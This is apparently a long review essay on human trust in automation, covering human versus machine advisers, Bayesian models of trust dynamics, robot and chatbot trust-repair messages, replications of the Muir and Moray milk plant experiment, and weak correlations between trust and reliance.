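People may imagine very different things when they are told only that an adviser is "a person" or "a machine". Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann examined this in two studies published in 2007. In the first, participants read descriptions of advisers who were human or automated, and expert or novice. Participants expected the automated advisers to be more reliable at both levels of expertise. But they trusted the human expert more than the automated expert, and the automated novice more than the human novice.

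In the second study, participants screened luggage with an adviser that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. Afterwards, they rated their trust in automation higher than their trust in humans. But when the adviser was right only 70% of the time, its errors made them less willing to follow an automated expert than a human one. As in the 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, people favoured the machine in their ratings but not in their behaviour.

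In three experiments, Rieger and colleagues gave 823 people advice from an artificial intelligence, a conventional decision support system or a human expert. Depending on the experiment, participants assessed loans, estimated the number of malignant cells in simulated X-ray scans, or judged the reactivity of containers in a chemical plant, and they always made the final decision themselves. Half received one obviously wrong recommendation, and the rest received only correct ones. The table gives average trust across both groups.

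| Task | Human expert | AI | Conventional system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 84.7 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| X-ray scans | 82.6 | 65.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemical plant | 78.8 | 66.8 | 67.1 |

Participants trusted the human most in all three tasks, contrary to the perfect automation schema, which predicts high initial trust in machines. The wrong recommendation lowered trust in the X-ray and chemical plant tasks, and probably also in the loan task, where average trust was 77.7 with the error and 81.5 without it. The researchers found no sign that participants forgave the human more readily than the machines.

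Participants also thought the human took more responsibility for the advice, with average ratings in the X-ray task of 5.1 for the human and 2.7 for the AI. This suggests that people apply Barber's expectation of responsibility to machines only weakly. But the preference for humans reversed when participants imagined being judged themselves. They would rather have an AI or a conventional system than a human decide on their own loan, perhaps because they expected less bias.

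The human adviser's expertise explains part of the conflict with earlier results. The human adviser in these experiments was an expert, whereas participants in some earlier studies may have pictured someone much like themselves. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2024), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, tested this with another X-ray task and three descriptions of the adviser. Participants trusted the human expert most, the AI next and the human novice least. Each adviser's advice was perfect, then imperfect, then perfect again, and trust fell and recovered by similar amounts under all three descriptions.

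None of these advisers was a real person the participants could see or talk to. Some participants may not have believed that the human expert existed, which would have made the comparison partly between two labels on a computer screen.

### A human and a robot make the same mistake

*Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026) used partners who were physically present. Forty participants built figures from blocks by following a teammate's instructions. The teammate was a person for half of them and a humanlike robot called Navel for the others. In the second round the teammate gave wrong instructions, so the participant built the wrong figure. The teammate then apologised, explained the mistake and promised to do better, and the third round went well. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after each stage.

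| Rating | Teammate | Before the mistake | After the mistake | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust | Human | 5.94 | 4.63 | 5.75 |
| Overall trust | Robot | 4.75 | 4.42 | 5.24 |
| Competence | Human | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 |
| Competence | Robot | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
| Benevolence | Human | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.58 |
| Benevolence | Robot | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |

Overall trust fell by 1.3 points for the human and only 0.3 for the robot, the reverse of what Guo had predicted. Participants judged the mistake itself similarly, rating the two teammates' competence almost the same at every stage. The smaller drop for the robot therefore does not show that people forgive robots more.

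The difference comes largely from benevolence, the belief that the teammate cares about one's interests. For the robot, this rating rose by more than a point after the mistake. A mistake is unlikely to convince people that a robot cares more, so participants were probably just getting used to it. They also trusted the robot much less at the start, so they had less trust to lose. Willingness to rely on the teammate, which the questionnaire measured separately, fell from 6.10 to 4.35 for the human and from 4.71 to 4.34 for the robot. It then recovered to 5.70 for the human but only to 4.92 for the robot.

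Guo reports that trust in the human did not fully return to its starting level. The estimated shortfall was 0.18 points, but the 95% credible interval ran from a loss of 0.55 to a gain of 0.19, so trust may well have recovered completely. Guo found participants partly through friends, and several friends and a sister played the human teammate. Some participants may therefore have felt unusually warm towards their partner from the start, which could have affected the results.

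Other experiments have varied how humanlike the machine is. Adam Waytz and colleagues put 100 people in a driving simulator in 2014. Some drove the car themselves, some had a self-driving car, and others had a self-driving car with a name, a gender and a voice. *The effects of personality and locus of control on trust in humans* cites this work as evidence that people expect a vehicle with humanlike features to perform more competently. When another driver caused an accident, people blamed the named car less than the unnamed self-driving car.

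Ewart de Visser and colleagues compared advice from a computer, an avatar and a human in three experiments published in 2016. As the advice became steadily less reliable, trust fell less when the adviser was more humanlike. With humanlike attempts to repair trust, these differences largely disappeared.

This resistance to bad news resembles the behaviour of the high-trust couples in Holmes and Rempel's study, who treated a disappointment as a small part of a good relationship. But a humanlike appearance may also lead people to expect ordinary human mistakes, in which case an error would surprise them less and give them less reason to change their minds. The effect has a drawback for designers, because the advice in these experiments was getting worse, and people who kept trusting it were less well calibrated.

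### How trust changes from trial to trial

Most comparisons of human and machine partners measure trust only a few times. Researchers who study only machines have followed it more closely. In one experiment that Yang and colleagues describe, Dietrich Manzey and colleagues tracked trust in an automated aid over 20 successes and one or two failures. Trust fell sharply after the failures.

Yang and colleagues studied what happens when failures are more frequent. Their 75 participants memorised pictures, then tried to pick the familiar one from each of 40 pairs. For each pair, they first answered alone, then saw the recommendation of an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. After giving a final answer and learning whether it was correct, they rated their trust in the aid.

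A wrong recommendation from the aid lowered trust more if the participant's final answer was also wrong, and a correct one raised trust more if the participant's own first answer had been wrong. The second effect is reasonable, because correcting a mistake is evidence that the aid is useful. The first is harder to justify, because the aid was equally wrong whether or not the participant followed it. Psychologists call this outcome bias, and they have also found it in judgements of doctors' decisions and footballers' performances. So people judge machines and each other alike in this respect, but they show the same bias when judging gambles, which suggests that it has little to do with trust.

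Yang and colleagues base their account of trust on three properties. A person's trust at any moment depends on their trust just before, failures affect it more than successes do, and it settles as the person gains experience with the same machine. Yaohui Guo and Jessie Yang put these properties into a mathematical model in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. The model extends the count of good and bad trials described earlier by weighting failures and successes differently.

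It treats a person's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a draw from a Beta distribution. This is a probability distribution whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Here α represents the evidence in the machine's favour and β the evidence against it. The rule for updating trust is a form of Bayesian inference:

- After a success, add the success weight to α and leave β alone.
- After a failure, add the failure weight to β and leave α alone.
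- The predicted trust is α ÷ (α + β).

The researchers estimate each person's starting values and weights from that person's ratings. An invented operator starts with α at 4 and β at 2, and has a success weight of 1 and a failure weight of 3. The table covers her 20 trials, one of which is a failure.

| After trial | What happened | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No experience yet | 4 | 2 | 67% |
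| 5 | Five successes | 9 | 2 | 82% |
| 6 | One failure | 9 | 5 | 64% |
| 7 | One success | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 8 | One success | 11 | 5 | 69% |
| 20 | Twelve more successes | 23 | 5 | 82% |

The failure lowers her trust by about 18 percentage points, and she needs 14 successes to regain them. Had it come after 50 successes instead of five, her trust would have fallen only from 96% to 92%. Early failures therefore do more immediate damage in the model, but the order of successes and failures makes no difference in the long run. Nineteen successes and one failure leave her trust at 82% whether the failure comes on the first trial or the last.

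The weights also determine where trust settles. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the operator gains on average 0.9 points of favourable evidence and 0.3 points of unfavourable evidence per trial, so her trust approaches 75%. Someone who weighs failures more heavily than successes will underrate a good machine even with unlimited experience.

Unlike Lee and Moray's trust transfer function, in which old events fade until they hardly matter, Guo and Yang's model keeps counting every trial. Each trial becomes a smaller part of the total as more are added, so predicted trust responds slowly if a machine that has already been used for many trials improves or gets worse.

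In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked participants to identify the dominant colour in an image with help from automation that got better or worse. In the first experiment, trust fell when reliability declined, but also in a group whose automation started at 50% reliability and improved. In the second, trust rose in a group that started at 70%. The researchers concluded that trust is hard to rebuild after a poor start, and recommended that people begin using automation only once it is reliable enough.

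People can distrust an aid after a poor start without holding a grudge. If someone expects an aid to be right 80% of the time and finds that it is right 50% and then 60%, she should lower her opinion of it even while it improves.

The same model does not fit everyone. In 2022, Shreyas Bhat and colleagues sorted people working with a simulated robot into three groups. Some adjusted their trust roughly as a Bayesian model predicts, some swung widely between high and low trust, and some trusted the robot little throughout. An average over all three groups might not describe anyone well. Researchers could test Muir's analogy by using the model to estimate the failure weight for people with a human partner and for people with a machine partner, and comparing the two.

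### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

People who let each other down usually say something about it, and many machines can now do the same. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) defines trust repair as an act by which an autonomous system tries to raise trust after a violation has lowered it. If a milk pump has delivered 26 litres a second instead of 20, its screen could display any of four kinds of message:

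- An apology expresses regret, and may accept the blame.
- A denial rejects the blame, for example by attributing the error to the operator.
- An explanation gives the cause, such as air in the pipe.
- A promise is a commitment that the error will not happen again.

Real messages often mix these. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists an explanation and a promise among the possible components of a full apology, along with regret, an acknowledgement of responsibility, an offer of repair and a request for forgiveness.

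To measure how a message affects trust after a failure, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same failure but gets no message. Otherwise they may credit the message with a recovery in trust that good performance would have produced anyway. Guo's study of human and robot teammates has this weakness, because every participant received the apology, explanation and promise together and then had a successful round.

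Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert combined the results of 22 studies that did include such a group, with 3,763 participants. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that the attempts at repair had a statistically significant effect, and that apologies and explanations worked best. But Esterwood called the effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Psychologists conventionally call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had received an apology would have a 56% chance of trusting the robot more than someone who had not, compared with 50% if apologies did nothing.

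A small average can hide larger effects in particular cases. In research on trust between people, Peter Kim and colleagues found in 2004 that an apology repairs trust better than a denial after a competence failure, but that a denial can work better after an accusation of dishonesty, because an apology confirms the guilt. Studies of robots have found part of the same pattern. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites work by Sarah Sebo and colleagues in which an apology helped when people attributed a robot's error to a lack of competence. It also cites Bai and Chen, who found that blaming external factors repaired trust best and admitting an integrity problem repaired it least.

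Yet denial, which also shifts the blame elsewhere, does badly in other studies. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on how robots should recover from failures, reports that apologies in which a robot accepts the blame can do better than denials, and that a denial is sometimes worse than no message. The findings are compatible if people want information. "There was air in the pipe, and it has cleared" gives the operator a reason to expect better performance, while "It was not the pump's fault" does not. If she can see that the pump was at fault, the false message also counts as a second failure.

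*Robot Broken Promise?* reports an online study in which a robot repeatedly gave verbal and non-verbal signals that did not match. Participants lost more trust when it promised to improve and then failed again than when it only apologised. This is perhaps the closest thing to betrayal in research on machines. But a robot that breaks a promise gives people two reasons to trust it less, because it has performed badly and made a false prediction. Muir's operators likewise lost trust in a pump with a false display.

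*WSM-Aware HRI* reports that apologies, explanations and promises restore less trust as failures accumulate. Again, anyone paying attention would react this way, because an apology that has twice been followed by another error no longer suggests that the problem is under control.

Researchers have begun to ask the same questions about AI assistants. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared three kinds of chatbot apology: a rote formula, an expression of empathy and an explanation of what went wrong. People generally preferred the explanation, but they disagreed about the best response to a hallucination, in which a chatbot confidently produces something false. People are less used to colleagues who invent a reference without noticing than to colleagues who forget or misunderstand. The study measured which apologies people preferred and had no condition without an apology, so it doesn't show how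 much trust any of them restored.

*Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, on failures in online health consultations, starts from the view that trust is harder to rebuild than to create, because a violation also causes negative emotions and fears of further harm. Overall trust in Guo's robot was higher after the mistake and repair than at the beginning, which is a partial counterexample. But the robot's mistake was a wrong arrangement of blocks, which is much less frightening than wrong medical advice.

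An apology can also raise an operator's trust in a pump that is still faulty, making her trust less well calibrated. An accurate explanation is safer because it can help her predict the next error as well as encourage her to keep using the pump. But even an explanation can fail. Dzindolet's students relied more on the aid after receiving one, whether or not that reliance was warranted.

### Which results support Muir's analogy

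A result supports the analogy only if people react to human partners in a similar way, and if learning from experience alone would not produce that reaction. The main results compare as follows.

| Result with machines | Is it similar with people? | Would ordinary learning produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust falls after errors and recovers with good performance | Yes | Yes |
| One failure outweighs one success | Probably, but few experiments compare the two | Yes, if the person expected success |
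| An error costs more trust when the final outcome is bad | Yes, in judgements of doctors and athletes | No |
| An AI gets less trust than a human expert with the same record | No | Only if people start with different beliefs |
| Delegation does not depend on how the partner sees the operator | No | Yes |
| A broken promise costs more trust than a simple apology | Probably | Yes |

Only outcome bias passes both tests, and it isn't specific to trust. The falls and recoveries in trust fail the second test, as they did in Lee and Moray's experiment.

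The experiments may have tested the analogy on the wrong kind of failure. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that most evidence of similarity between human and automated partners comes from traditional uses of automation, where people judge effectiveness and efficiency. Nearly all the failures described above are failures of competence, which people can forgive in a colleague without feeling betrayed, because betrayal requires a breach of duty.

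*Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support* (2023) tests something closer to such a breach. In two experiments with 170 and 154 participants, a person, an automated system or both together made preselections for hiring or bonus payments. Some participants received a preselection of mostly men, which suggested unfair bias. People trusted fully automated decisions less in general, but their reaction to the apparent bias did not depend on who or what had made the selection. This gives the analogy some support where it is most doubtful. However, the samples were small for comparing three kinds of decision support, and people who see a biased shortlist from a machine may be blaming the employer that chose to use it.

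## What happened when the milk plant experiment was repeated, 2018 to 2022

Muir and Moray's experiments became some of the most cited work on trust in machines, but nobody repeated them for about twenty years. Jieun Lee and colleagues in Japan and the United States then rebuilt the simulation. They announced their plan in *Revisiting Trust in Machines* (2018) and hypothesized that trust would depend mostly on faith at first, then on dependability and finally on predictability. Muir and Moray had found this same order, although Muir had predicted a different one.

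### Five reports of three experiments

The results appear in a thesis and two journal papers that overlap, so it is easy to count the same operators twice. Lee's 2020 thesis contains two milk plant experiments, Study I and Study III, with a driving experiment between them. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) evidently reports Study I, because the procedure and main findings are the same.

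Long and colleagues reported two experiments in 2022. The second used engineering students and matches Study III, and the results chapter of the thesis refers to their paper, which was then under review. The first is probably the American experiment that Lee mentions but doesn't describe, which used the same program and questionnaire. If so, the milk plant experiment has been repeated three times, in Study I, Study III and the American experiment.

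The table compares Muir and Moray's first experiment with the two repeats in the thesis.

| | Muir and Moray | Study I | Study III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 male engineering students | 12 male students, 9 analysed | 12 engineering undergraduates (6 women), 10 analysed |
| Training | At least 7 sessions, until the score reached 80% | At least 8 sessions, until the score reached 80% (average 9.7) | Until the score reached 80%, or 7 sessions (average 4.5) |
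| Bonus | Yes | No | No |
| Runs with each plant | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Average score | 97.3% | 93.58% | 87.45% |
| Time in automatic mode | 11.67% | 63.87% | 26.86% |
| Effect of control errors on trust | Lowered it | Not significant | Not significant |
| Effect of display errors on trust | Lowered it | Lowered it | Lowered it |
| Best predictor of trust: first use of automatic mode | No figure | Dependability | Dependability |
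| Best predictor: first training session | Faith | Dependability | Dependability |
| Best predictor: last training session | Dependability | Dependability | Faith |
| Best predictor: plant without faults | Predictability | Dependability | Dependability |
| Better predictor: competence or responsibility | Competence in 8 of 9 plants | Responsibility in 8 of 9 | Responsibility in 7 of 9 |
| Correlation of trust with time in automatic mode | "High positive" | 0.31 | 0.09, not significant |

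Lee left out three operators in Study I and two in Study III because their main vats ran dry and the plant shut down. Leaving them out was reasonable, since they had no complete set of runs, but it removed some of the people who had the most trouble with the plant.

### Faults in the pump and its display

Random display errors lowered trust by nearly the same amount in both repeats. In Study I, average trust was 83 with an accurate display and 75 with a randomly wrong one. In Study III, the averages were 84 and 75. The two studies had no participants in common, so this is probably the most solid result in the thesis.

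Control errors had no statistically significant effect on overall trust in either group. Average trust was about 80 when the pump was exact, 76 when it delivered a constant 10% too much, and 80 when its error was random. Muir and Moray's operators, by contrast, had trusted the pump least when its error was random. The results may differ simply because the random errors were small in the rebuilt plant and may have been larger in Muir's.

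The repeats support Muir and Moray's finding that a sign of incompetence can lower trust without doing much harm to production. The constant control error lowered the score most, by about four percentage points in Study I and six in Study III. The random display error was the one that clearly lowered trust, but it lowered the score by less than one point in Study I and by three in Study III, and neither drop was significant.

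### Dependability came first

In the repeats, dependability was the best early predictor of trust. Muir had expected it to be predictability, and she and Moray had found it to be faith. In Study I, dependability was the best predictor at every stage, by itself explaining 86% to 92% of the variation in trust, while faith explained 26% to 69%. In Study III, it was the best predictor at three of the four stages. Long and colleagues summarise their two experiments the same way, with dependability the best predictor at the start and predictability and faith becoming important later.

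The wording of the questions may be enough to explain this. The researchers measured dependability by asking how far the operator could count on the pump to do its job, and overall trust by asking how far the operator trusted the pump. Most people would hear these as almost the same question. Lee quotes Rempel and colleagues as saying that dependability probably captures the more common understanding of trust. If it does, dependability ratings should follow trust ratings closely whether operators have had one session or fifty, and we learn little from the result about how trust develops.

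The other two questions, on predictability and faith, are less closely related to ordinary trust. A pump that is always wrong by the same amount is predictable, but an operator may still not trust it. The faith question was whether the pump would cope with "other system states in the future", and an operator who is new to the plant may have little idea what those states are.

Faith was the best predictor of trust once in the repeats, at the end of training in Study III. Lee tried to explain this by looking at what the operators understood at the time. Dependability was the best predictor when they felt they understood the pump, and faith was the best predictor when they felt they understood the heater, which usually came later. Perhaps people who understand the whole plant feel able to judge how the pump would cope with something new. But this explanation was formed after the results were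 known, and it is based on about a dozen people.

Dependability was also the best predictor of trust at most stages of the driving experiment in the thesis, both for drivers who had received detailed information about possible failures and for those who had not. Fifty-six drivers aged 19 to 75 used a simulator in which the car steered, kept its speed and changed lanes by itself. On the third of four drives, the automation handed back control on a bend with five seconds' notice, because of either sudden fog or a malfunction. Average trust was 62 after that drive and rose to 68 after the fourth, which had no problems.

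The driving questionnaire, as printed in the thesis, uses the same question for dependability and for faith, asking how far the driver could count on the automation to do its job. This may be a misprint. If it isn't, the drivers answered one question twice, and any difference between the two "bases" is noise. The experiment also can't show whether trust predicts use, because the researchers encouraged everyone to switch the automation on and nobody tried to switch it off.

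Lee recommends more detailed questions for future work, and some evidence suggests they would help. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, analysed a later questionnaire with several statements for each of Lee and See's three bases of trust: performance, process and purpose. The answers fell into three distinct groups, as the theory requires. People can apparently tell the bases apart when researchers ask about each in several ways. Nobody has yet repeated the milk plant experiment with such a questionnaire.

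### Why the ranking of predictors is unstable

Stepwise regression, which the repeats copied from Muir and Moray, picks one of two predictors even when both are equally good. The chosen predictor usually has a very small p-value, but this only tests whether it predicts trust at all, not whether it predicts trust better than the other one.

Correlated predictors make the ranking less stable still, and in Study I the correlation between competence and responsibility ranged from 0.64 to 0.97, depending on the plant. Statisticians measure the damage with the variance inflation factor, which for two predictors is:

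Variance inflation factor = 1 ÷ (1 − r²)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two predictors. This correlation multiplies the variance of each predictor's estimated separate effect by the factor, and the margin of error by the factor's square root.

| Correlation between the predictors | Variance inflation factor | Margin of error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.64 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
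| 0.80 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 0.90 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2 |

Lee followed a common rule of thumb and treated a factor above 10 as a problem. In Study I, the factors for competence and responsibility exceeded 10 in two of the nine plants. But the margin of error widens gradually as the factor rises, with no jump at 10. At a correlation of 0.90 the factor is only 5.3, yet the margin of error is already more than twice as wide as it would be with no correlation. With nine operators, it was very wide even before this increase.

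The three bases of trust had the same problem. After the first training session in Study I, dependability explained 92% of the variation in trust and predictability explained 83%, but the two were too closely correlated to separate. So Lee ran another regression without dependability, in which predictability and faith together explained 84%. A researcher who had not asked about dependability would have concluded that trust begins with predictability and faith.

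The gap was much larger after the operators first used automatic mode. Dependability then explained 90% of the variation, while predictability and faith each explained less than half. Dependability also led at the start of the other repeats, so its early lead is unlikely to be pure chance. Results for the later stages differed between repeats, so those could be due to chance.

Lee calculated in advance how many participants the first repeat would need. Ten people would give a better than 80% chance of detecting an association between faith and early trust, if it was as strong as in the original. Faith was associated with early trust in Study I. But the calculation didn't cover the disputed question, which is whether faith predicts trust better than dependability does. Comparing two correlated predictors can take far more than ten people.

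### Competence and responsibility change places

Muir and Moray found that competence predicted trust better than responsibility did, while the repeats mostly found the opposite. The one exception in the original was the plant with a constant control error and a random display error, where responsibility was the better predictor. In both repeats, competence was the better predictor for that plant. Lee considers whether cultural differences between Canada and Japan, or changes in society since the 1980s, might explain the reversal. Coincidence seems a better explanation, because the two predictors are so closely correlated.

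The general shift towards responsibility may have a practical reason. One of the responsibility questions was how well the pump maintained the volume in the system. Operators who leave the pump in automatic see it doing this, while those who enter flow rates by hand will mostly notice whether the pump delivers them, which is a matter of competence.

Study I fits this explanation. Responsibility was the better predictor among the three operators who used only automatic mode, and competence was better among the three who used only manual mode. Study III does not fit, because responsibility was still the better predictor even though operators ran the pump by hand almost three-quarters of the time.

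### A weak link between trust and use

The correlation between trust and time in automatic mode fell from 0.31 in Study I to 0.09 in Study III, where trust accounted for less than 1% of the variation in use.

These figures are much less precise than they look. If all 324 pairs of numbers in Study I were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.31 would run from 0.21 to 0.41. If the 36 pairs from each of the nine operators carried no more information than one pair, it would run from −0.45 to 0.81. The same two calculations for Study III, with 90 pairs from ten people, give −0.12 to 0.29 and −0.57 to 0.68. The correct intervals lie somewhere between these extremes, so the repeats don't provide evidence of a fairly strong link, but they don't rule one out either.

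How people used the controller suggests why the link was weak. In Study III, the average time in automatic mode with the fault-free pump was 30%, with a standard deviation of 48.3. Exactly these figures would result if three operators used automatic mode for the whole run and the other seven never used it. Most operators seem to have kept to one mode, however the pump performed.

The faults lowered trust but didn't change most people's choice of mode, and the averages for the nine plants show the same pattern. In Study I, average trust ranged from 73 to 85 across the plants, while time in automatic mode stayed between 60% and 68%. In Study III, average trust ranged from 71 to 87 and time in automatic mode from 23% to 31%. Operators in Study III used automatic mode slightly more with an honest display (30% of the time) than with a faulty one (about 25%), as expected, but the difference was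 not statistically significant.

The correlation of 0.31 may therefore come largely from differences between people. The three operators in Study I who used only automatic mode gave the pump higher ratings than the three who used only manual. Lee calls the difference significant, but the reported p-values are above 0.4. With three people in each group, the usual rank test cannot produce a p-value below 0.1, even if everyone in one group rates the pump higher than everyone in the other.

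Two further questions in Study III separate trust from choice of mode more directly. After each run, Lee asked the operators whether they trusted the pump and which mode they preferred. They said they trusted the pump after 75 of the 90 runs, but preferred automatic control after only 27. These answers are consistent, because the first question was about the pump and the second about its controller.

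Training had a similar effect. After first using automatic mode, ten of the 11 operators said they would like to use it, mainly because it was convenient and they expected a high score from it. By the time of the experiment, six of the 11 were running the pump by hand. Their trust in the pump had generally grown during training, but so had their self-confidence. Lee and Moray's rule would predict this shift to manual control if self-confidence grew faster than trust.

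The rule did less well in the experiment itself. Operators used automatic mode 31% of the time when they rated their trust above their self-confidence, and 25% of the time when they rated their self-confidence higher. The difference is in the predicted direction but very small for a rule that is supposed to determine the choice.

Some operators used the automation more after their trust in it fell, the opposite of what Muir predicted. They had used automatic mode during training and switched to manual when the experiment began. Their manual control was poor, and several runs failed. They then rated their trust very low but went back to automatic, presumably because they had even less confidence in themselves. Such cases would pull the correlation towards zero or make it negative.

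The correlation between trust and use in these results has received little notice. An online atlas of replications run by FORRT, an organisation that promotes open and reproducible research, lists one replication of *Trust in automation. Part II*, the 2021 paper, with the outcome "failed". That outcome refers to the order in which the bases of trust develop, not to the claim that people use machines they trust, which is the claim most designers would consult the original for. The summaries of both journal papers also focus on dependability and give no correlation between trust and use. Study I did find a positive correlation, as Muir and Moray had, but it was much smaller than "high" suggests.

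### Why the results might differ

Lee favors the explanation that people have changed. Automation was unfamiliar to most people in the 1980s and is now everywhere, so today's operators may judge a machine as a whole from the start and be more willing to leave work to it. This could explain why dependability came first, but it is a less convincing explanation for the use of automatic mode. The operators in Studies I and III came from the same university and generation, yet one group used automatic mode 64% of the time and the other 27%. The 27% figure is closer to Muir and Moray's 12% than to 64%.

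Culture is another possible explanation, since both groups in the thesis were Japanese and the original operators were in Canada. Lee cites research by Toshio and Midori Yamagishi which found that Japanese people trust others in general less than Americans do. Translating the questionnaire might also have brought "trust" and "count on" closer in meaning than they are in English. But the American repeat also found that dependability predicted trust, so neither culture nor translation can be the main reason for that result. Culture might still affect how readily people hand over control.

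The original plant's unknown settings could matter a good deal. Lee set the normal flow at 20 litres a second, following an example in the original paper, but a picture of the original screen shows 80. At 80, a constant 10% control error would empty the vat in about one minute instead of four, so Muir's operators may have faced faults that they could not overlook.

Some of Lee's operators overlooked errors. In interviews after Study I, nine of the 12 said they had noticed errors, but they could not say how control errors differed from display errors. Muir and Moray reported that their operators could tell the two apart. The difficulty Lee's operators had would help explain the weak effect of control errors on trust, and perhaps the weak link between trust and use. If operators barely notice the differences between nine pumps, they have little reason to change modes between them, and a correlation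 between trust and use is hard to detect when neither varies much.

The effect of the missing bonus is harder to assess. Muir and Moray's operators could earn extra money, while Lee's received a fixed 2,460 yen a session. *Understanding Is Key* warns that incentives in laboratory studies are only substitutes for real ones and may lead to different behaviour. Lee thought that the students in Study III made little effort to understand the plant, perhaps because they only had to score 80%. But a bonus does not in itself favour either mode, because it gives operators a reason to choose whichever they think will score higher. Many operators in Study I chose automatic for that reason without a bonus.

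Differences in training do not seem to explain why the operators in Study III used the controller much less than those in Study I. The Study III operators had about half as many sessions, so they should have been less sure of their manual skills and more inclined to use the controller.

Chance could account for much of the difference in use. Because most operators kept to one mode, one person with a different preference could move a group's average by ten percentage points or more. The averages of 64% and 27% are roughly what we would see if six of nine people in one group and three of ten in the other preferred automatic mode. If the two groups were alike, a difference at least that large would occur almost one time in five.

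## How closely trust and reliance are linked across studies, from signallers to AI assistants, 2018 to 2026

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who had used a machine for a few hours. Railway signallers in Britain have worked with one automatic system for years, and their mistakes delay real trains. In *Understanding Is Key* (2018), Nora Balfe, Sarah Sharples and John Wilson compared signallers' trust in this system with how often they overrode it.

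### Signallers and a system they knew well

The system, Automated Route Setting, uses the timetable to set a route for each train, and decides which train goes first when some are late. It does not show which route it will set next. A signaller who disagrees with it can switch it off, stop it from working on one stretch of track, or set a route manually before it does.

The researchers observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres. All were men who had used the system for at least five years. An observer watched each signaller for 90 minutes in the late afternoon, noting every five seconds whether he was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated to signalling. Each signaller then rated 19 statements about the system, including "I trust ARS", on a five-point scale.

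Signallers at the same workstation dealt with almost the same trains but behaved very differently. Across all the observations, signallers spent from 1% to 19% of their time intervening and from 16% to 73% only monitoring.

Balfe and colleagues compared each signaller with the others at his workstation and sorted 19 of them into groups. The eight who intervened least trusted the system more than the five who intervened most, and were more likely to agree that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. The test result for trust corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, but leaving out the six signallers in the middle exaggerates the figure. With 13 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.86.

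The researchers tested 19 statements against three activities, so about three of the 57 comparisons should reach significance by chance. Nine were significant, but none would remain so after the usual correction for multiple tests.

Ratings of the system's competence did not differ between the groups, and Balfe and colleagues suggest that understanding may matter more than competence in real workplaces. But the signallers all agreed that the system performs well in normal running, and most thought it performs badly during disruption. Ratings this similar can't explain why signallers behave differently. Muir and Moray varied their pump's competence, whereas every signaller had the same system. Its competence may still be every signaller's main reason for using it.

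Most signallers considered the system less competent than themselves, yet only one chose not to use it. Lee and Moray's rule about trust and self-confidence predicts that many of them would have chosen manual control. But signallers don't have to choose between automatic and manual control, because they can leave the system on and correct it when they disagree.

A single observation was also only a rough measure of a signaller's habits. The researchers happened to observe one man twice at the same workstation, on days when everything was running smoothly, and he intervened much more on one day than on the other.

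### The average correlation across people

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both. The average correlation across people was "quite low", so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

Patton's thesis contains an earlier version of the review that lists the individual figures, 25 correlations between trust and some form of use, from ten papers. They range from −0.23 to 0.71 and average 0.15, which means trust explains about 2% of the variation in use. If we picked two people at random from a group with this correlation, the one with more trust would use the machine more about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if trust and use were unrelated.

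The average is approximate. Weighting each correlation by its number of participants raises the average only to about 0.16. One paper gave a figure for a significant correlation but not for a nonsignificant one, which Patton thinks may have skewed the average slightly.

The highest correlation, 0.71, comes from Muir and Moray's second experiment. Patton also lists −0.16 for the same paper, presumably from the first experiment. If so, the "high positive correlation" in Muir and Moray's summary applies to only one of their two experiments. Patton gives six participants for each. With so few people, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from −0.24 to 0.97 for the 0.71 and from −0.86 to 0.75 for the −0.16, so the two correlations don't clearly differ from each other or from the average of 0.15.

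The list includes three negative correlations from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment with 18 people, ranging from −0.17 to −0.23, probably one for each of the two pumps and one for the heater. So in the experiment that gave researchers their best-known equation for trust, people who trusted the plant more used its automation slightly less, if anything.

The link between trust and use probably varies from one situation to another, and small samples do not explain all the variation between studies. In a 2020 study by Chien and colleagues with 360 participants, trust had a correlation of 0.30 with following the automation's advice when the automation did less of the work, and only 0.09 when it did more. Chance is unlikely to produce such a large difference with that many people.

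### How trust and use can rise together

Patton and Wickens also examined experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Higher reliability increased both trust and dependence, but it raised trust ratings twice as much. For instance, an improvement that raised average trust by 20 points out of 100 might raise average use by 10 percentage points.

This result is compatible with the low correlation across people. A reliability experiment compares the average for a good machine with the average for a bad one, so differences between individuals largely cancel out. Arun, Beth and Carl, the invented operators from earlier, all trusted and used the better controller more, although the most trusting of the three used it least.

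Use may rise more slowly than trust because it takes more effort to change a way of working than an opinion. Someone who already uses a machine all the time also can't use it more when it improves.

The early plant studies could produce a higher figure if the researchers pooled every operator's runs with every version of the plant. Suppose that all operators react to the different plants in the same way. The pooled correlation is then:

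Pooled correlation = √(a × b) × correlation between plants + √((1 − a) × (1 − b)) × correlation between people

Here *a* is the share of the variation in trust that comes from differences between plants, and *b* is the same share for use. The correlation between plants is calculated from each plant's average trust and average use.

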